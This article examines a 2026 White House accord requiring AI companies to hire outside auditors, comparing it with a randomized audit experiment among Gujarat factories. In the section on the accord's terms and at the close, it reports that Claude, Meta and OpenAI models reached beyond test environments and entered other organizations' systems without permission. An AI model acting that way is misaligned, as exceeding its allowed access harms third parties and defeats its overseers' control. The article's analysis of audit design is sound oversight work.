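Because there are few companies to compare, researchers could instead compare launches within one company. Microsoft, for example, reviews enough products each year that it could randomly assign some lower-risk ones to central reviewers and others to reviewers inside the product groups, much as researchers have used random assignment to study auditors. If outside testers then examined all the products without knowing who had reviewed them, the results would show which arrangement caught more faults, but not whether either group of reviewers could delay a frontier model on which the company's revenue depended.

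## Outside auditors and the White House accord

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company can choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. In a large experiment in India, researchers changed how polluting factories got their auditors, and false reports became much rarer and the factories polluted less. The accord contains almost none of the researchers' changes.

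### What the companies signed

Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft did not sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) relays most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

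1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

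The passage on hacking follows several accidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during tests and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

The fourth layer is the most promising because it lets an auditor report bad news to directors without going through the managers whose controls failed. It also makes the directors responsible for fixing those controls.

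The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

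In this order, the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. The board committees may also hold their first meetings before any auditor has findings to report because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline.

The White House also described the auditor's job less specifically in December than the accord does. In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, the internal team and the auditor are both to "monitor model safety". Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. A firm that only reviewed a model's test scores might satisfy the December wording without examining those controls.

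Some companies could meet several of the deadlines without changing much. OpenAI, for example, could designate its existing safety teams and board-level safety committee. Creating a new team with its own staff would be a larger change for Meta, which dispersed its central Responsible AI team in 2023.

### Who would learn of a bad result

The published terms let the company choose its auditor. They do not mention fees, which the hiring company normally pays, or specify which models, records or employees the auditor may examine. The company and its auditor will presumably settle fees and access in a private contract.

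The auditor's report goes to the board committee. The accord does not require the company to show the report to the government or the public, though the signatories wrote that the audits would give customers and the public confidence. If the report finds a problem, the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes it, but the committee has no deadline and does not have to hold back a release in the meantime.

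A company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord. The government does have ways to pressure developers, but officials cannot use them in response to an audit report they never see. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. In October, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

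Meta's August settlement over teenagers' use of social media also requires an outside auditor, on much stricter terms than the accord's. That auditor will report to state attorneys general. The auditor Meta hires under the accord will examine its controls on frontier models, where an accident could do more damage, but will have no guaranteed access and will report only to Meta.

OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows why the scope of an audit matters. The company asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only one week of events, which excluded the warnings in May and June. But METR later published a report on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, so invited evaluators can still report unwelcome findings.

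In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped design. Schellman sells audits of this kind and could gain from stricter rules, but the gaps are plain from the accord's terms.

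Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and independent checks on the quality of their work. Companies could still choose and pay their auditors under these proposals.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit yearly environmental audits. Before the experiment, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The auditors already had to be certified.

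Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, whatever the auditor found.
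- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine particles such as soot), while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Careless measurement would have scattered readings on both sides of the limit, so the auditors were probably choosing numbers that would pass.

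Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory's pollution as legal when it was not. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move an average factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The overall improvement was modest and came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator.

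Because the researchers chose the factories at random, this is much stronger evidence of causation than the studies of banks' risk officers. Cautious factory owners could not choose the stricter audit, so differences in caution cannot explain the result.

### Why the auditors became more honest

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules. Their training and equipment were the same, so the incentives must have made the difference. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

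Under the old rules, an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect the factory to hire someone more lenient the next year. Factories wanted only a passing number, so they also had little reason to pay for careful measurement. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing lenient auditors, and the fixed fee meant auditors lost no money by reporting honestly. Repeat measurements made it risky to file a false report, and the bonus gave auditors a financial reason to be accurate.

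The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It does not prove that repeat tests are enough when an AI company still picks its own auditor, nor does it prove that every audit a company pays for is worthless. Public companies in the United States pay their own financial auditors, but the law puts a committee of the board in charge of hiring them, and an outside oversight board inspects the auditors' work.

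The factories' response also depended on the regulator, which read the reports and could shut down a factory. More honest reports might not have reduced pollution if they had gone only to the factory's owner.

### How the accord and the planned standards body compare

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry standards body, which could supply some of what the accord lacks. The body doesn't exist yet, so the last column of this table lists what it could do.

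| Condition in the experiment | White House accord | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|
| The client did not choose the auditor | Lacks this, since each company hires its own | Could assign auditors from an approved list |
| A central pool paid a fixed fee | Does not provide for a pool | Could collect the money from its members |
| Independent experts repeated some measurements | Does not require this | Could pay a second evaluator to repeat some tests |
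| Accurate auditors earned more | Does not require this | Could reward accuracy or drop careless auditors |
| A legal limit defined a failure | Leaves this open until the companies set minimum standards | Could write one standard for all its members |
| A regulator read the reports and could punish | Lacks this, since the reports go to the company's own board | Could publish reports or expel a member, but would have no legal power |

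The accord has an outside assessor, a named recipient for the reports and a body responsible for repairs, which are all useful parts of an audit system. But before the reform, factories in Gujarat also had outside assessors and a regulator to receive their reports, and most violations still went unreported.

The planned body would have a conflict of interest of its own, because the companies that wrote its rules would also have to pass its audits. Directors from outside the industry could reduce this problem, especially if members could not remove them after an unfavorable decision. In 2023, the three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, which shares safety research and good practices. The planned body would go well beyond that if it could check whether its members followed the standards.

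Copying the experiment exactly would be difficult. An engineer can compare a factory's emissions with a legal limit, but there is no agreed numerical standard for a frontier model's safety. Few evaluators have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Randomly assigning evaluators from a short list would do less to make audits independent if half the list had conflicts of interest.

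Repeat tests are easier to adapt. A second evaluator could receive the same version of a model and rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests. Large differences in the results would need an explanation, even if neither evaluator had been dishonest. But two honest evaluators can run the same inadequate test and miss the same danger, so repeat tests would do little to close a gap between means and ends.

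### The argument over voluntary audits

According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the administration prefers cooperation with AI companies to regulation, and the vice president praised this approach at the signing event. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Newsweek, as cited in *Media Monitor* (2026), praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing". The signatories argued in the accord that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They promised to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

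Speed is a good argument for this approach. The companies agreed to deadlines about two months after they signed, while US rules for offshore oil spill plans still date from 1997. A standard for frontier models could become outdated before a legislature finished writing it. Voluntary testing has also worked in some cases. OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards after British and American government testers broke through them, although no law required either company to allow the tests.

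But those testers worked for governments and were not paid by the companies. Companies can also weaken or withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause training. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Newsweek's commentary argued that morality was a strange basis for regulating such a dangerous technology.

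Critics also object to secrecy. In September, before the accord, advocates of AI policy asked Trump to publish the government's separate framework for early access to models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The accord is public, but the audit reports need not be, so outsiders could know that an audit took place without learning anything about its results.

Evidence from the chemical industry supports the critics. After the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984, US manufacturers set up a program called Responsible Care, which had no explicit penalties for members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the program. Companies chose whether to join, so the program may not have caused the difference, but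 membership was a poor indicator of progress.

US nuclear operators provide a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants. But they were already subject to a federal regulator that could close a plant, and AI developers face no equivalent. The best argument for the accord is therefore that it is a trial of methods that a law could later make compulsory. Legislators could judge that trial only if the companies published enough about how it went.

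### What could be visible by mid-2027

The announcement of an auditor's name in January will show only that the company met a deadline. By the middle of 2027, about six months later, several more informative facts could be public:

- **Who hired the auditor.** A contract with the board committee would give the auditor more protection than one with the managers responsible for the controls. The company could also disclose what other work it buys from the firm.
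- **What the auditor could examine.** Models in internal use matter especially, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Access to monitoring records and private interviews with staff would help too.
- **What counts as a failure.** The minimum standards due on January 31 could specify results that a company must act on, or they could merely require it to have a process.
- **Whether the internal team is new.** Its budget, its number of full-time staff and its managers' names would show whether the company had added capacity or renamed an existing group.
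- **What the auditor found.** Even a summary would be useful if it described the scope, the unfavorable findings and the company's reply.
- **What the company changed.** A delayed release, a paused training run or a repaired control would be the best evidence, particularly if the auditor confirmed the reason.
- **Whether a critical auditor keeps the contract.** This may take more than a year to learn, but a company that replaced its auditor soon after a bad report would recreate the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

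A missing report in June would prove little, since the auditors have no deadline. Six entirely favorable reports would be more worrying, and would resemble the Gujarat audits, which nearly every factory passed. Three of the six companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached beyond test environments, so a careful auditor should find something to criticize in at least one of them.
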